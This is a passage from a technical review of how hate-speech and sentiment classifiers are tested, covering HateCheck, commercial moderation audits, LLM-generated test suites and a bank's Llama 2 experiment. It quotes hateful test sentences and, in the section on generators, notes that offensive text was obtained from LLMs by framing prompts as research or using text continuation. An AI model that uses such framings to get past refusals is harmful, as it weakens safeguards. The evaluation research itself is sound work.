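| Counter speech that quotes hate | Non-hateful | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter speech that refers to hate | Non-hateful | 141 | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Positive statements about a group | Non-hateful | 189 | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| All cases | | 3,728 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

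Negated hate means sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die." The BERT classifiers got about one in eight of these right, and Perspective got 5 of 133. Counter speech is a reply that condemns a hateful remark, often by quoting it. The interviewees had mentioned it more often than any other problem, and the tests confirmed that it is a problem for the classifiers. A platform that deletes whatever such a classifier flags would delete the posts of people who object to abuse as well as those of the abusers.

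The BERT classifiers have accuracy gaps of 28.3 and 32.7 points, but these totals are hard to interpret because 69% of the cases in HateCheck are hateful, compared with about 5% of the tweets. The accuracy of the program that never flags anything would fall from 94.2% on the tweets to 31.2% on HateCheck, a gap of 63 points, even though it has no particular trouble with negation. Results for single tests don't have this problem, since every case in a test has the same label.

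The average score on a single test can combine very different results. The first BERT classifier was right on 39.5% of the cases with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves. It got every case right with a word reclaimed by women and every case wrong with the three words reclaimed by gay people. On cases made from the same templates, with only the name of the group changed, it was right on 34.9% of those about women and on 69% to 74% of those about each of the other groups.

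### Contrasting pairs

SiftNinja scored 100% on five of HateCheck's eleven non-hateful tests, but it also missed 91% of the hateful cases, so its good results came from flagging very little. Perspective did well on hateful cases partly because it flagged so much.

Tests with contrasting pairs expose both habits. Suppose each case of hateful profanity has one harmless partner, and a classifier gets credit only if it labels both correctly. A classifier that always gives the same answer would then score 0%. If a classifier's accuracies on the two sides are a and b, the share of pairs it gets right lies between a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. SiftNinja averages 50.7% over the two profanity tests but would get only 1.4% of the pairs right. The first BERT classifier would get between 81.9% and 82.9%, so it does distinguish the two uses of profanity.

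Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) turned small edits to existing test texts into a general method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. The people who built a dataset take texts from its test set and edit them slightly, usually so that the correct label changes. A text and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a classifier passes only if it labels all of them correctly. Other researchers have edited film reviews in a similar way. The edits hardly change the length or style of the original test texts, so a drop in accuracy is easier to attribute to the edited words than with short sentences from a template. However, someone has to edit every text by hand.

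### Commercial moderation services in 2024

The services in these experiments have since changed. A more recent audit, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), covers Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. The researchers sent them more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They used existing datasets instead of the HateCheck cases, so their figures do not show directly whether Perspective has improved on negated hate.

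The services did much worse when the hate was implicit. Amazon's service missed 8.1% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, a collection of long and mostly explicit comments, but 51.9% of those in ToxiGen, whose machine-written texts belittle groups without using slurs. For Perspective, the figures were 20.9% and 75.4%. Perspective missed so many ToxiGen texts partly because of the cut-off score used to flag them. When a hateful and a harmless ToxiGen text are picked at random, Perspective scores the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts, so a lower cut-off would have caught more hate but also raised more false alarms.

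Hartmann and colleagues also ran an invariance test in which they took about 35,000 sentences that mention a marginalised group, replaced the group's name with that of the corresponding majority group, and compared the scores. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service, and "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was small for some other groups, and words for Latinx people lowered the score in most comparisons.

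Finally, they read a sample of the errors on two datasets and sorted them by likely cause. Neutral sentences that only mention a group accounted for 6% to 27% of the false alarms, depending on the service. Counter speech accounted for 6% to 9% and negation for 0% to 5%. These shares depend on how common each kind of sentence is in the data, so they can't be compared with the accuracies on HateCheck.

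The best service probably still depends on the data and the cut-off. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared detectors on text written by LLMs and found large differences between them. OpenAI's omni-Moderation came first with an F1 of 0.891, but with cut-offs chosen to give the highest F1, which a customer with no labelled data could not do.

### HateCheck on models from 2025 and 2026

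The strongest LLMs now get nearly all of HateCheck right. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.976 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.974 for GPT-5.6 Luna, two commercial models from OpenAI. Jev, a cheaper commercial model that only chooses between answers it is given, reached 0.960. Perspective's results from HateCheck's first trial give a macro F1 of about 0.70.

Each of the new models received HateCheck's definition of hate speech along with the text. The definition states that counter speech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs are not hateful, whereas the BERT classifiers had to learn such distinctions from labelled tweets. The test cases may also have been in the new models' training data, because HateCheck has been public for years. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three smaller LLMs on HateCheck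 and could rule out earlier exposure only for Flan-T5, because there was no clear information about the training data for Llama 3 and Mistral.

Results in other languages are weaker. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the templates to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese and tested twelve LLMs. OpenAI's o3 was best in all four languages, with F1 scores from 80 to 89 out of 100. The models generally did well on direct threats and slurs. They scored lowest on counter speech and were also weak on negated hate, as in the original English experiment.

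More training on hate speech can lower a model's HateCheck score. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, trained a version of the open model Qwen3 on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets and then ran HateCheck in several languages. The trained model was almost perfect on the non-hateful cases but did poorly on slurs, and its overall result was lower than before the training. A developer who tested only the non-hateful cases would have judged it a success. The BERT classifiers, by contrast, had been less accurate on non-hateful cases than on hateful ones.

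### What a pass can establish

A wrong answer to a clear, correctly labelled sentence proves that the classifier has a fault, but a good result on a test rules out only one particular weakness and does not establish a general strength. Röttger and colleagues call this negative predictive power. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about fairness. The three commercial sentiment services correctly labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, whereas BERT always labelled them negative if they contained "black" or "gay" and positive if they contained "Asian" or "straight". The services' results show only that they were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

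If a classifier gets all 133 cases of negated hate right and the cases are independent, its true failure rate on such sentences could still be as high as 2.2%, at 95% confidence. If the cases come from 19 templates, each filled with seven groups, and the classifier treats all groups alike, there are only 19 independent observations, and the figure rises to about 15%. Both figures apply only to sentences like those in the test, not to sarcasm, coded language or anything else the test leaves out.

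Paschalides and colleagues also tested their models on 3,203 real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, so the two scores can be compared directly. The table gives macro F1.

| Model | HateCheck | Real comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.976 | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.974 | 0.691 |
| Jev | 0.960 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.782 | 0.719 |
| Decider | 0.730 | 0.801 |

The labels may explain some of the drop for the top three models. About three people judged each real comment, and the researchers kept those on which a majority agreed, whereas HateCheck's cases were written to be unambiguous and the doubtful ones were removed. A model can therefore lose points on real comments for reasonable answers that the annotators didn't share. But the labels cannot easily explain why the models rank differently on real comments, since all of them were tested on the same ones. Decider, a small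 model with two billion parameters, has the lowest HateCheck score in the table and the highest score on real comments, 0.12 above GPT-6 Sol.

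## Experiments with test cases written by language models

Writing templates by hand is slow. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an annotator needs about an hour to write five to seven templates, which cover only one or two capabilities. At that rate, HateCheck's 460 templates would take 66 to 92 hours, not including time to check the labels. An LLM can write hundreds of varied sentences in minutes. However, the author of a template decides the correct label in advance, whereas an LLM asked for a negative sentence sometimes writes a neutral one. Researchers therefore need a way to find the mislabelled cases. They also have to choose between writing general cases and searching for sentences that a particular classifier gets wrong.

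### Extending existing cases

Yang, Haque and colleagues (2022), in *TestAug*, took cases from CheckList and had GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, write more of the same kind. For sentiment classifiers they used these steps:

1. Give GPT-3 the description of a test, such as a negative sentence with a negated positive word, and three CheckList cases, such as "No one admires the seat."
2. Let GPT-3 continue the list. One of its sentences was "No one appreciates that air traffic controller."
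3. Have two annotators read 30 to 50 of the new sentences for each test. If about 90% or more are valid, accept GPT-3's output for that test without a filter.
4. For the other tests, collect at least 100 valid and 100 invalid sentences, and train a RoBERTa classifier on them to discard invalid output.
5. Turn the new sentences into templates. "Appreciates" also occurs in a CheckList case, so software can replace it with other verbs from CheckList's word list.

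An example of an invalid sentence is "This food isn't bad, but I wasn't expecting much." GPT-3 wrote it for a test in which an opinion changes from negative to neutral, but the sentence contains no such change.

Yang and colleagues generated 3,275 new sentences from 292 seed sentences, and 1,441 new templates from 29 existing ones. The new suite was also more varied than CheckList. Its Self-BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many word sequences each sentence shares with the others, was 0.63, compared with 0.85 for CheckList. The researchers estimated that the new procedure reduced manual work by 98%, because it produced 1,441 of the 1,470 sentiment templates. This estimate is based on the number of templates rather than hours worked, and it leaves out the time that annotators spent reading GPT-3's output.

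To find out which suite exposes more faults, the researchers set aside cases from both suites as a common test set, trained each classifier further on the remaining cases of one suite, and measured how often it failed on the test set. DistilBERT failed on 29.5% of the test cases before this training, 6.5% after training on CheckList cases and 3.9% after training on TestAug cases. For RoBERTa the figures were 14.2%, 3.7% and 1.6%. BERT failed on 9.0% after training on CheckList cases and 8.3% after training on TestAug cases, a difference much smaller than the standard deviation of about 4 points across repeated runs. TestAug's suite was also probably much larger, so it offered more training examples and may have supplied most of the test set. The comparison therefore only moderately supports the claim that the GPT-3 cases find more faults.

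### A person and an LLM taking turns

TestAug's sentences stay close to the seed cases, whichever classifier is under test. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, built a tool called AdaTest that moves gradually towards sentences on which one classifier fails:

1. The tester opens a topic, such as negated positive statements, with a few cases.
2. The tool puts about seven cases from the topic into a prompt. Those closest to failure tend to go at the end, where they influence GPT-3 most.
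3. GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 new cases, and the tool runs the classifier on all of them.
4. The tester looks at the few with the worst results, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics.
5. The tool uses the kept cases in its next prompt, and the cycle starts again.

One tester began with "This is not good", and the sentiment classifier gave it a 0 probability of being positive. A few rounds later, the tester had reached "I didn't think the pizza was any good" (0.28) and then "I didn't think the eggs were very good" (0.94).

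Ten people with a background in machine learning used AdaTest and CheckList to look for failures in Microsoft's sentiment service and in GPT-2, an older language model that suggested the next words of a sentence. They had eight minutes for each combination of tool and topic. After removing invalid cases and near-duplicates, the researchers counted about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest only once, and the difference was one case.

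In CheckList's original tests on the same sentiment topics, Microsoft's service had failure rates of only 4% and 0%. Yet the participants found that it labelled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral. Microsoft may have changed the service between the two studies, but the example also illustrates how a set of templates can miss a failure caused by changing one letter.

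In another experiment, 24 Americans with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that Perspective scored as toxic. For each topic, they spent five minutes typing their own sentences, with the score updating at every keystroke, and then ten minutes using AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Participants always used AdaTest second, so they had some practice by then. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which leaves a factor of about four.

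Half of the participants were progressive and half conservative, and each wrote statements for both sides. Other people from each side then judged whether they could imagine posting the statements written for that side. They accepted statements by members of their own side about twice as often as statements by members of the other side. A tester who doesn't belong to a group may therefore be a poor judge of test cases that depend on what its members would write.

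AdaTest's loop seems to matter more than access to an LLM. A software team had already used CheckList and data generated with GPT-3 to improve a classifier that finds tasks in emails. After a five-minute demonstration, two team members used AdaTest, which ran on the same GPT-3, and in an hour found many faults that the team had not known about.

### Writing to a specification and filtering

In AdaTest a person approves every case, whereas Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) used software for this in *GPT-HATECHECK*. They considered HateCheck's sentences too simple and too similar across groups, so they had GPT-3.5 write new ones for 24 of HateCheck's 29 functionalities, leaving out the five about spelling.

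1. The researchers wrote an instruction for each functionality, starting from HateCheck's definition. Where the results were poor, they reworded it, added an example or listed the slurs to use.
2. They inserted the names of HateCheck's seven groups and requested 40 messages for each combination. This gave 5,874 messages in total, including some that target no protected group.
3. They checked each message with an entailment model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another. For negated hate, "That text contains a negation" had to follow from the message. Software then deleted the negation words, and "That text contains hate speech" against the group had to follow from the rest.
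4. They kept the 4,731 messages that passed every check, or 81%.

The first check in step 3 removed "Women deserve to be celebrated and empowered", which GPT-3.5 had written as an example of negated hate although it contains no negation. The second check is useful because it should remove friendly sentences that happen to contain "not".

People then read the messages about trans people and those that target no protected group. There were 951 of these messages before filtering and 744 after. Three paid annotators judged each message, and one doctoral student (the expert in the table) also judged whether it fitted the functionality it was meant to test.

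| Human check | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree with the intended hate label | 91.48% | 92.65% |
| Expert finds that the message fits the functionality | 83.28% | 88.57% |
| Majority of annotators find that it fits | 76.77% | 78.57% |

The filter improved the suite only slightly and discarded many good messages. Going by the expert's percentages, about 133 of the 207 discarded messages (64%) did fit their functionality. This matters little when new messages are easy to generate, but if the entailment model tends to reject unusual wording, the suite loses some of its most interesting cases. The annotators' judgements of fit are hard to use because their agreement was barely above chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.05, against 0.63 for the hate labels). Nobody checked the messages about the other six groups in this way.

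Some errors remained. The first message for reclaimed slurs was "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur. Another message calls for the eradication of heterosexuals but is labelled non-hateful because it belongs to the functionality for abuse of groups without special protection.

Jin and colleagues ran HateBERT, a BERT model with extra pretraining on abusive text, on both suites. It was less accurate on the GPT-3.5 cases for 13 functionalities and on the HateCheck cases for 8, with differences of under 3 points for the other 3. Its accuracy was up to 30 points lower on the GPT-3.5 cases than on HateCheck for hate in a later clause, hate phrased as a question, and negated positive statements, such as "disabled people are never capable of achieving success."

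The GPT-3.5 cases were mostly harder than HateCheck's when the correct label was hateful (harder in ten functionalities, easier in one) and mostly easier when it was non-hateful (harder in three, easier in seven). HateBERT's average hate score was lower on the GPT-3.5 cases for both hateful texts (0.77, compared with 0.91 on HateCheck) and harmless ones (0.36, compared with 0.63). GPT-3.5 often expressed hate without slurs or swearing, and HateBERT probably relies heavily on such words. This reliance alone could explain much of the pattern across functionalities.

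### Searching for disagreement

GPT-HateCheck needs a list of functionalities before the LLM writes anything. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, reversed the order, generating sentences first and looking for patterns afterwards:

1. Take five words from each of 100,000 sentences in film reviews and have Llama 2 7B, a small open LLM, continue the text. Keep the first sentence of each result.
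2. Have both the classifier and Llama 2 estimate whether each sentence is positive. Llama 2 gets four labelled examples first.
3. Keep the 10,000 sentences with the largest differences between the two probabilities.
4. Have people read these sentences, look for recurring phrases and guess what causes the errors.
5. Write a template with a known label for each suspected cause, fill it with different words and measure the classifier's accuracy.

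The researchers tested a large RoBERTa classifier, fine-tuned on 15 sentiment datasets, and a DistilBERT classifier. They were 92.4% and 91.0% accurate, respectively, on the SST-2 validation set. The search led to 12 patterns. The table shows accuracy in per cent on some of the templates.

| Example | Correct label | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This book is not awful." | Positive | 99.8 | 100.0 |
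| "I don't think this book is awful." | Positive | 46.9 | 70.5 |
| "I can't find anything awful to say about this book." | Positive | 6.0 | 91.5 |
| "I was blown away by this book." | Positive | 0.0 | 98.8 |
| "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." | Positive | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| "I thought this book was nice. I was wrong." | Negative | 44.8 | 57.3 |
| "This book is a perfect little atrocity." | Negative | 0.0 | 0.0 |

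RoBERTa did well on several templates on which DistilBERT did poorly, and its 10.17% accuracy on "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." is far from typical. Changing the second sentence to "But I was wrong." raised its accuracy to 22.5%, with failures on 3,731 of 4,814 sentences.

The search finds failures but does not estimate how common they are. Step 3 always returns 10,000 sentences, even for an excellent classifier. RoBERTa's 10.17% may therefore concern a phrase so rare that it hardly affects held-out accuracy.

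People are also needed in step 4 because Llama 2 makes mistakes too. Its accuracy on the SST-2 validation set was 93.0%, barely above RoBERTa's. With only two labels, exactly one of the two models is right whenever their predictions differ. If both are wrong on 2% of sentences, RoBERTa alone is wrong on 5.6% and Llama 2 alone on 5.0%, so almost half of the disagreements are Llama 2's errors. Ranking the sentences by the size of the difference may raise the proportion of RoBERTa's errors among the top-ranked disagreements. Sentences that both models get wrong tend to rank low, so the annotators may never see them.

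Zhao and colleagues also tested two toxicity classifiers and found eight patterns. RoBERTa labelled "This book is awful" and similar sentences as toxic 91% of the time, which suggests that it had learned to treat criticism as abuse. Llama 2, the generator, sometimes ended sentences with random characters, so the researchers added 60 to 70 of them to a threat that RoBERTa otherwise recognised. Its accuracy fell below 6%, while adding ten characters had hardly any effect. The annotators also noticed that the classifiers often misread irony and similes, but they couldn't turn these into templates. Methods that end in templates may therefore leave out failures that people have already seen.

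### Starting from linguistic rules

The methods described so far rely on a person or another model to check the labels. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Testing Linguistic Capabilities of NLP Models*, instead derive each label from a rule. Their tool, ALiCT, uses BERT only to suggest extra words and doesn't have an LLM write whole sentences.

1. A researcher writes a capability as a formal rule. For negation at the end, the rule selects sentences with a negative label, puts "I thought that" in front and adds "but it wasn't".
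2. The tool applies the rule to a labelled dataset. "The movie was bad" becomes "I thought that the movie was bad but it wasn't", which should now be positive or neutral.
3. The tool compares the sentence's grammar with that of a large collection of text to find places where another word could go, and BERT suggests words for them.
4. It keeps a suggestion only if the word is neutral, has the right part of speech and leaves the sentence within the rule.

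ALiCT produced more failures than CheckList and HateCheck for 22 of 25 capabilities. The number of failures also depends on how many sentences the tool generates and how many of them have wrong labels. Graduate students agreed with about 86% of the sentiment labels and 81% to 82% of the hate speech labels. A classifier that always agreed with the students would therefore fail roughly one sentiment case in seven.

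Many of the errors come from the dataset. Lee and colleagues examined 53 of the original sentences on which the tool and the readers disagreed, and traced 30 of the disagreements to ambiguous phrases. For instance, "The movie is so thoughtlessly assembled" counted as positive because of its score in the dataset. A rule can also be too broad. The rule for hate expressed through a negated positive statement puts "I do not think that" before any post with a non-hateful label, so as written it would classify even a negated remark about the weather as hate speech.

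### Starting from bias categories

Invariance tests avoid part of this difficulty because they need no sentiment label. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) uses LLMs to generate such tests for social bias in sentiment classifiers.

1. The tester names a type of bias and the groups to compare, such as gender with "he" and "she".
2. The LLM lists stereotypes associated with each group, such as "leader" or "nurturer", and writes sentences about them.
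3. The LLM rewrites each sentence for the other groups. If the rewritten sentence is identical to the original, the tool discards it, since the original probably doesn't mention the group.
4. Further prompts produce versions with different words, grammar or topics. Between 78% and 93% of the first sentences were positive, so one prompt also has the LLM reverse the sentiment.
5. The classifier fails if it gives versions for different groups different labels, or scores more than 0.2 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

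With GPT-3.5 as the generator, the average failure rate of 14 widely used sentiment classifiers was 5.8% on gender, 11.2% on race, 17.0% on religion and 20.5% on disability. These rates don't show which bias is strongest, because the tests don't all compare the same number of groups. A case counts as a failure if any two versions differ, so a disability case, which compares four groups, has six pairs that can differ, while a gender case, which compares two, has only one.

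CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs written by crowd workers, produced higher failure rates in five of the seven bias categories, even though each of its cases has only two versions. But some of its pairs are flawed because they change the group in a sentence that makes sense for only one group, so the higher failure rates don't make it the better test.

Varying the wording revealed more biases. On average, 118 of the original sentences exposed a bias in a classifier, while 51 versions with different words and 8 with different grammar exposed biases that the originals did not. For example, a classifier treated "he" and "she" the same in an original sentence about someone who enjoyed programming, but differently in a version that began "Immersed in coding, he/she effortlessly created intricate algorithms".

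The LLM sometimes changed more than the group. In one case, a Christian athlete trained for a basketball tournament, a Jewish athlete for the Maccabiah Games and a Muslim athlete for a Kabaddi tournament. The LLM had introduced a stereotype, and any difference in scores could be due to the event rather than the athlete's religion. Automatic filtering removed 1,279 cases (17.6%), and two of the researchers removed another 635 by hand.

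### What better generators have changed

As language models improved, researchers used them for more of the work. In 2022, GPT-3 continued lists that people had started. Two years later, GPT-3.5 wrote cases from instructions, sometimes with only HateCheck's definition. In AutoTestForge, the LLM also generates the sentence structures, the templates and the words to put in them. It scores each template for fluency and returns only those that score at least 9.5 out of 10. Software then produces the sentences, and several models vote on whether each label is correct.

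Xing and colleagues report an average failure rate of 30.9% for sentiment classifiers, higher than with existing datasets and tools. But replacing people with a vote among models could introduce wrong labels. DistilBERT and RoBERTa each misclassified about 90% or more of the sentences like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." If most of the voting models had the same weakness, the vote would replace the correct label with a wrong one, and a classifier that got the sentence right would appear to fail.

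How readily LLMs write offensive text has changed less predictably than how well they write. Yang and colleagues gave up on hate speech tests because GPT-3 would not produce profanity. GPT-3.5 did produce it when the prompt stated that the messages were for research, but Jin and colleagues found Llama 2 much more restrictive. Zhao and colleagues still obtained toxic sentences from Llama 2 by having it continue five-word fragments instead of following an instruction. Kardkovács and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B partly because these models rarely refused prompts about stereotypes. The most capable LLM may therefore not be the most useful one for tests of hate speech or bias.

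All the generators in these experiments are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so a suite written today would probably contain fewer errors. Checking may improve the most. GPT-6 Sol's nearly perfect HateCheck result suggests that a current LLM could judge hate labels far better than the models in the 2024 experiments. A current LLM would also help as the reference model in the search for disagreement. If the reference model were 98% accurate and shared half of its errors with RoBERTa, about 87% of the disagreements would be RoBERTa's mistakes, up from a little over half in the earlier example.

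Jin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 struggled to write test cases for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that resemble slurs, two functionalities for which HateCheck's developers had written cases individually. A stronger LLM might manage these, but someone would still have to know that they matter and decide to test them.

### What each method needs and what it can miss

| Method | Work for people | What it can miss |
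|---|---|---|
| TestAug | Provide seed cases and label output to train the filter | Capabilities without seed cases |
| AdaTest | Choose topics and judge the suggested cases | Topics that the tester never opens |
| GPT-HateCheck | List functionalities, write instructions and define the checks | Anything not on the list, and good cases that the filter rejects |
| SynthEval | Read disagreements and write templates | Errors that the reference model shares, and patterns that don't fit a template |
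| ALiCT | Write formal rules and provide labelled texts | Capabilities that are hard to express as a rule |
| BTC-SAM | Name the groups and remove invalid cases | Bias against groups that nobody named |
| AutoTestForge | Describe the task and its labels | Weaknesses that most of the voting models share |

AdaTest and SynthEval are better suited to finding faults in one classifier than to comparing several, because the search favours sentences that are hard for the classifier it started with. Ribeiro and Lundberg developed a set of cases against Microsoft's sentiment service and then ran it on Google's. Most topics immediately revealed failures, but the immigration topic revealed none until GPT-3 had suggested another round of cases. Google's service would have appeared to handle that topic better than Microsoft's if the comparison had used only the original cases.

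## An experiment with four classifiers and tests written by Llama 2

Most of the classifiers in the experiments with LLM-written cases were transformers or commercial services. Li and colleagues ran the same generated cases on two simpler classifiers, logistic regression and LightGBM, both with TF-IDF features, and on two transformers, DistilBERT and BERT.

Three of the four researchers, Ying Li, Rahul Singh and Tarun Joshi, worked in model risk management at the American bank Wells Fargo. The fourth, Agus Sudjianto, was at the software company H2O.ai and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024), another paper from Wells Fargo, describes this kind of work. Banks use models to assess credit risk and detect fraud, and people independent of the developers review the models and look for the root causes of possible failures. A single accuracy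 figure is of limited use for that because it doesn't show where the errors are.

The 32,847 oldest Amazon reviews formed the training set, and the 7,030 newest formed the held-out set. The reviews are about books, music, videos, toys or mobile apps, and each text is a review's headline followed by its body. BERT's 512-token limit can hardly have affected the comparison, because only 0.55% of the held-out reviews are longer than that.

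### From reviews to test cases

Li and colleagues wanted a test suite that covers all the subjects in the reviews without anyone having to write templates. They first sorted the reviews into groups. The language model gtr-t5-large turned each review into a list of 768 numbers, giving similar lists to reviews with similar meanings. The program UMAP compressed each list to a few numbers, and K-means, a standard clustering method, divided the reviews into five clusters.

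The clusters were almost the same as the product categories. About 95% of the reviews belong to the main category of their cluster. The researchers could have used the shop's own categories for this dataset instead of clustering the reviews, but clustering would be useful for texts that nobody has sorted.

Next they chose ten reviews to represent each cluster. The most typical reviews are often near copies of each other, such as "Five stars!" and "five stars!!!", so they used a method called maximal marginal relevance. It picks one review at a time, always the candidate D with the highest value of

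(1 − λ) × sim(D, Q) − λ × max sim(D, D′)

Q is a list of word weights for the whole cluster, calculated with a variant of TF-IDF, and sim measures how similar two such lists are, with a maximum of 1 for identical lists. The maximum in the formula is taken over the reviews D′ already picked, and λ controls the penalty for repetition. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

Suppose the method has already picked "Five stars!". If "five stars!!!" has a similarity of 0.9 to the cluster and 1 to the review already picked, its value is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.05. A complaint about a scratched CD, with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, has a value of 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20, so the method picks the complaint. With λ = 0, the values would be 0.9 and 0.6, and the method would pick the near copy. The researchers also kept the proportions of positive and negative labels in the ten reviews the same as in their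 cluster.

The formula still favours reviews with typical vocabulary, and it selects only fifty reviews in total. A kind of sentence that occurs in 0.5% of reviews is therefore unlikely to get into the suite.

The chat version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters generated the test cases. It was prompted to act as an honest customer who writes short, simple and clear reviews of one sentence, and to write several test cases based on the chosen review. The prompt also contained a worked example, which Llama 2 had written from a random review. The example needed to have the same label as the chosen review, because otherwise the new cases tended to take on the example's sentiment.

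Llama 2 turned a complaint about a small and expensive Lego set into "Tiny box for the price! Not worth it." Another review praised a Kindle game as addictive and "way more fun" than other free ones, and Llama 2 turned it into a sentence describing the game as "so engrossing that I found myself unable to stop playing it".

Fifty reviews with about four cases each gave roughly 200 cases. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with three random seeds on both the training reviews and the held-out reviews. The three suites from held-out reviews contain 596 cases in total but only 474 without duplicates, probably because the procedure picked some reviews more than once. The suites from training reviews overlap less, with 558 of 583 cases left.

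A negative review can contain praise, so the researchers could not reuse the labels of the original reviews for the cases. Instead, they had Llama 2 label each case as positive, negative or hard to decide, and then checked the labels by hand. They removed ten mislabelled cases, most of which mixed praise and criticism.

Finally, Llama 2 reworded every case five times. For example, "Disappointing read with too much monotony" became "A lackluster reading experience with too much redundancy." This produced an extended suite of 2,825 cases from the held-out reviews. Li and colleagues assumed that each paraphrase had the same label as its original, and they do not describe checking this.

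### Results

The table shows accuracy in per cent. Both suites in it come from the held-out reviews.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Held-out reviews | Suite (474 cases) | Suite with paraphrases (2,825 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.77 | 92.83 | 86.44 | 82.44 |
| LightGBM | 91.38 | 91.66 | 80.30 | 74.73 |
| DistilBERT | 98.74 | 95.18 | 94.28 | 94.09 |
| BERT | 98.60 | 95.83 | 95.97 | 95.79 |

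BERT comes first on the held-out reviews and on both suites, followed by DistilBERT, logistic regression and LightGBM. The held-out reviews are therefore enough to identify the most accurate of the four. However, the differences between the classifiers change considerably on the suites. BERT's lead over logistic regression grows from 3.0 points on the held-out reviews to 9.5 on the suite and 13.4 with paraphrases. Logistic regression makes 1.7 times as many errors as BERT on the held-out reviews, 3.4 times as many on the suite and 4.2 times as many with paraphrases.

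If the cases are independent, the accuracy gaps on the suite, with 95% margins of error, are 6.4 ± 3.1 points for logistic regression, 11.4 ± 3.6 for LightGBM, 0.9 ± 2.2 for DistilBERT and −0.1 ± 1.8 for BERT. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps for logistic regression and LightGBM, while DistilBERT and BERT may have no gap. The true margins are wider because several cases come from the same review.

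The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 472 cases, so two of the 474 were probably left out. Out of 472, BERT made 19 errors, DistilBERT 27, logistic regression 64 and LightGBM 93. The suite can't show which transformer is better, because BERT made only eight fewer errors than DistilBERT and another round of training could easily reverse that.

LightGBM has the largest gap on the suite, although it does best on a common check for memorisation, which compares a classifier's accuracy on training and held-out data. It is slightly more accurate on the held-out reviews than on the training reviews, whereas logistic regression loses 5.9 points. A small difference on this check shows only that a classifier works about equally well on old and new reviews of the same kind, and the suite contains texts of another kind.

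LightGBM's training accuracy is also low for a method that can fit its training data very closely. More trees or different settings might have improved it, but the paper does not give the settings used. The LightGBM results are therefore better evidence about this particular model than about gradient-boosted trees in general.

The results were similar for the suites made from training reviews. Logistic regression scored 98.77% on the training reviews but 88.85% on short cases based on some of them, and LightGBM fell from 91.38% to 83.45%. DistilBERT scored 96.58% on the short cases and BERT 97.12%. All four classifiers were only 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate on the short cases from training reviews than on those from held-out reviews. Training on the underlying review affected accuracy much less than the change from a customer's text to Llama 2's.

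### Differences between seeds and topics

The next table gives accuracy in per cent on the three suites from held-out reviews before the researchers combined them.

| Classifier | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.0 | 89.5 | 83.7 |
| LightGBM | 78.0 | 82.0 | 80.6 |
| DistilBERT | 94.5 | 97.0 | 94.3 |
| BERT | 96.5 | 98.0 | 93.9 |

Both transformers beat both other classifiers on all three suites, and also on the three from training reviews. This is good evidence that the difference does not depend on a lucky choice of fifty reviews. DistilBERT's place above BERT for the third seed means little. The paper gives DistilBERT's accuracy as 94.28%, which is impossible with 196 cases, since 184 correct answers give 93.88% and 185 give 94.39%. It matches DistilBERT's score on the combined suite, so it may be a copying error.

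Li and colleagues conclude that logistic regression and LightGBM vary more from suite to suite than the transformers. This is true on the suites from training reviews, where the range is 10.5 points for logistic regression and 9.1 for LightGBM, against 5.1 for DistilBERT and 3.6 for BERT. But on the suites from held-out reviews, BERT's range of 4.1 points is about the same as LightGBM's 4.0. Sampling error alone would produce some difference, because with 200 cases the standard error is about 2.4 points for an accuracy near 86% and 1.4 points for one near 96%. The wider range is therefore only weak evidence that the simpler classifiers are unstable. The seeds also changed only the test cases, and the paper reports a single trained version of each classifier.

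For a breakdown by topic, the researchers clustered the cases again, which gave four groups this time. Accuracy is again in per cent.

| Topic | Logistic regression | LightGBM | DistilBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy quality | 88.43 | 84.14 | 96.36 | 97.53 |
| User experience of apps and toys | 86.21 | 75.31 | 95.88 | 96.50 |
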